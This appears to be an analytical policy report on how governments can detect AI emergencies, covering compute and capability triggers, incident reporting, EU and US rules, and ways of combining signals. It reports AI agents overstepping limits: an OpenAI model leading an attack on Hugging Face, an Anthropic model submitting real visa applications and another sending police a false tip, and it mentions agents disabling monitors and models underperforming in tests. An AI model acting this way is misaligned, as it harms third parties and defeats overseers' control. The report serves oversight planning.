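| Signs of lost control | Developer, sometimes a cloud company or victim | Only with access | Hours to weeks | Disabled monitors, ordinary faults | Missed alarm |
| Observed incidents | Victims, the public and the developer | Often, but not the cause | None for the first victims | Stealth, wrong guesses about the cause | Late or missed alarm |

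When a trigger is based on training compute, advance notice of a run gives governments weeks or months to prepare. Most large runs cause no emergency, so false alarms are more likely than missed emergencies, although efficiently trained models can stay below a high threshold.

The lead times for research speedup come from one theoretical model and could be badly wrong. Missed alarms are more likely because outsiders see only released models and the company chooses the baseline.

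A government needs access to a model to test its capabilities, unless the developer has published the weights. Any government with enough chips can then test the model, but most of the lead time has gone by that point. Earlier tests can miss a danger if the model performs below its ability or the scoring rule is too strict.

If signs of lost control are the trigger, the amount of warning depends on which sign counts as the trigger. At OpenAI, the first sign came 46 days before the Hugging Face attack, but the server takeover came only six days before it. A fast attack might leave only hours of warning. Ordinary software faults can cause false alarms, but at OpenAI people saw real signs and let the work continue.

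Governments can miss even incidents, which look like the easiest variable for them to observe. In 2026 the US government was itself a victim and apparently didn't know. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department had all 20 but didn't learn where they came from until Anthropic called in October. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, which Anthropic discovered 72 days later.

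Victims could keep better evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends that organisations store their own records of what agents do in their systems, where the agents cannot reach them. He has a commercial interest in the advice, but it is sound, because an agent that tampers with its developer's monitors cannot as easily alter a log on somebody else's computer.

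### Routes to private data

Governments can track chips and data centres without developers' permission, but tracking works much better when developers must also declare their training runs. The United States lost its reporting rule when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that contained it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

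The AI Act also provides the strongest general power to demand information. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require documents from developers of general-purpose models, and it has made its first requests. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

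These powers are much less certain for models that never reach the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have had trouble demanding access to it. California's subpoena to OpenAI shows that other authorities can compel answers too, but the state served it more than two months after the attack.

Government institutes can run their own tests instead of relying on a developer's scores. Developers give the UK AI Security Institute early access to models by agreement. The federal reviews that Trump ordered in June apply before public release, so they also don't cover models used only internally.

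Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Leading AI companies have already agreed to work with "independent auditors" under the White House Accord, which they and Trump signed in September 2026. These auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But the accord is voluntary, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes. Audits also help a government raise an alarm only if the government receives the findings quickly.

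Evaluators embedded in a company could see research speedup and early signs of loss of control as they develop. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, but no law requires either company to keep its commitment. METR's review of Anthropic also showed that a company can open its records and still redact the most useful analysis.

The monthly staff interviews that the 2024 US plan called for also depend on consent unless an investigator has legal powers. Whistleblowers can come forward without their employer's consent, but they need protection. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) urged Congress to pass stronger nationwide protections. It also recommended that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, on the grounds that voluntary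 sharing would probably weaken as companies had more to lose from openness.

Candid reporting also carries legal risks for companies. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. That information helps people prevent the next incident, but it also helps anyone suing the company. Under the WHO rules for outbreaks, the first notification starts a confidential conversation. A similar arrangement for AI would encourage frank reports, but companies would still hesitate if prosecutors and plaintiffs could easily obtain them.

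### New official triggers since October 2026

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, came close to announcing a trigger on 9 October, just after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents. Its leaders replied that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The leaders named no penalty and did not define an incident.

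A week later the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It remains doubtful that companies have a general legal duty to report. The task force's charter proposes examining whether to create one, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, but put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for early warnings from developers. The task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027. On 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build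 a last-resort defense*, still treated the recommendations as future work.

On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more precise definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A "control incident" is one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

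This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face case from late May, but California officials found that even the later attack did not qualify under the state's law.

The agencies have not turned the definition into a full trigger. They leave common severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to write its own criteria for now. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with the government while meeting any existing reporting duties.

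The word "uninstructed" is also hard to apply at the start of an emergency. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. That distinction helps investigators look for a cause, but early on nobody may know whether an attacker was involved, and the affected computers need isolating either way.

The United States and China have put even less in writing. Their presidents agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warns that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

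After the US and Chinese leaders met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also would not help an official decide when to use the channel. A workable first rule could be that each country calls the other whenever an AI agent from its territory enters the other's critical infrastructure, without waiting to establish why.

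### Verified findings or early signals

If developers hold the best evidence, a government may have to choose between waiting for proof and acting on weaker evidence. In its October 2026 commentary, the Cato Institute calls for independent findings before a US state governor uses emergency powers, and for time limits on their use. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would also decide in advance which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

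Cato bases its case on recent experience. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two states curbed their governors' emergency powers after the governors had already used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

CNAS argues for acting earlier. It says AI changes faster than policy, so most early rules will have to rely on projections. Safeguards also take time to develop, so a government that starts only once a threat has fully materialised will be late. CNAS adds that a disaster could set back the whole AI industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. However, it rejects policies "built solely on speculative fears".

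A simple calculation explains much of the disagreement. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, B the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > C.

If B is $1 billion, a $1 million inspection is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1%, but a $500 million shutdown is worthwhile only once p exceeds 50%. A weak signal can therefore justify an inspection but not a shutdown.

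The calculation is less helpful when B is enormous. If B includes human extinction, as Miotti fears, almost any value of p would justify almost any measure. Cato could fairly reply that an official who gains power by declaring an emergency should not also estimate p.

Defenders of early signals have a good reply of their own. Independent verification requires access, so a developer that refuses access could prevent the finding that would justify acting against it. Verification also takes time. If it takes V, the plan works only if

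A + V + R < L.

Cato answers the objection about speed by saying that its reforms would leave a governor free to respond in the first hours of a genuine crisis. This works well for the legislative vote, which comes later, but less well for the independent finding, which has to come first. V could be longer than the emergency unless a state that adopted Cato's rule already had its technical body in place, with staff on call and a legal right to enter a developer's premises.

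### Response capability before prediction

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) favor putting less effort into predicting emergencies. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they recommend that governments first work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises. They note that published thresholds differ between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm when a developer has crossed one. Disagreement about where a threshold should be, or whether a developer has crossed it, can block action.

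One example is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers would let that agency stop it. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, the scenarios vary along three yes-or-no dimensions, which gives up to eight combinations. This is meant to stop planners from repeatedly preparing for one kind of crisis. Of 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism.

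Raters then take each government capability and ask three questions about each scenario:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A planner can then search the ratings with different rules. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects.

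In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Such coordination is useful in nearly every scenario, but it rarely stops a crisis by itself. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

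Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitute for any of them. If each independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The raters also judged that governments could improvise very few of the 13 in time.

These rankings are tentative, and Mengesha and colleagues treat them that way. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team itself rated each one at most twice. Still, their argument is a strong reply to both Cato and CNAS, because neither a verified finding nor an early signal will help if no agency has the power and equipment to contain a system. Several of the capabilities would be useful whichever trigger a government chose, so it can start building them before the debate over thresholds is settled.

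The method's weakness is that, by the paper's own account, it "does not specify triggers". A government with excellent containment teams still has to decide when to send them in. A state that can shut down any data centre within an hour could also misuse that power, so the better its response capability, the more it needs the limits that Cato proposes.

### Combining triggers

A government can depend less on developers by using a signal it can see as grounds to inspect one that only developers can see. The AI Act already has a version of this, in which a warning from the scientific panel can lead the Commission to examine a model. Governments could also ask developers about research speedup when a new data centre is large enough for a record training run, or require them to search their agents' logs when a victim reports strange intrusions.

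Requiring two signals lowers the rate of false alarms but raises the rate of missed ones. Suppose a visible signal flags 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. An inspection recognises 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly condemns 5% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the results depend on how the government combines them:

| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems wrongly flagged |
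|---|---|---|
| Act only if both signals agree | 72% | 1% |
| Act if either signal appears | 98% | 24% |

The stricter rule suits a shutdown, and the looser one suits more monitoring or better security. In practice, the two checks' errors may not be independent. A developer that hides a training run may also prepare its staff for the inspector, in which case the second check adds less than calculated.

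The order of the signals also matters. In the Hugging Face case, the signal that outsiders could see came on 16 July, after the attack was over, so an inspection triggered by it could not have protected Hugging Face. An inspection triggered by a compulsory report of the server takeover might have done so.

If the disclosure of 16 July had obliged every major developer to search its agents' records, Anthropic might have found its model's visa application from May and corrected the test in time to prevent the other 19 applications in August. But a general order to search might not have been enough, because Anthropic did not discover the visa applications until late September, even though it had disclosed other breaches on 30 July. An effective order would have to name the evidence that developers must look for, such as any form, message or payment that an agent sent to a real organisation during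 a test.
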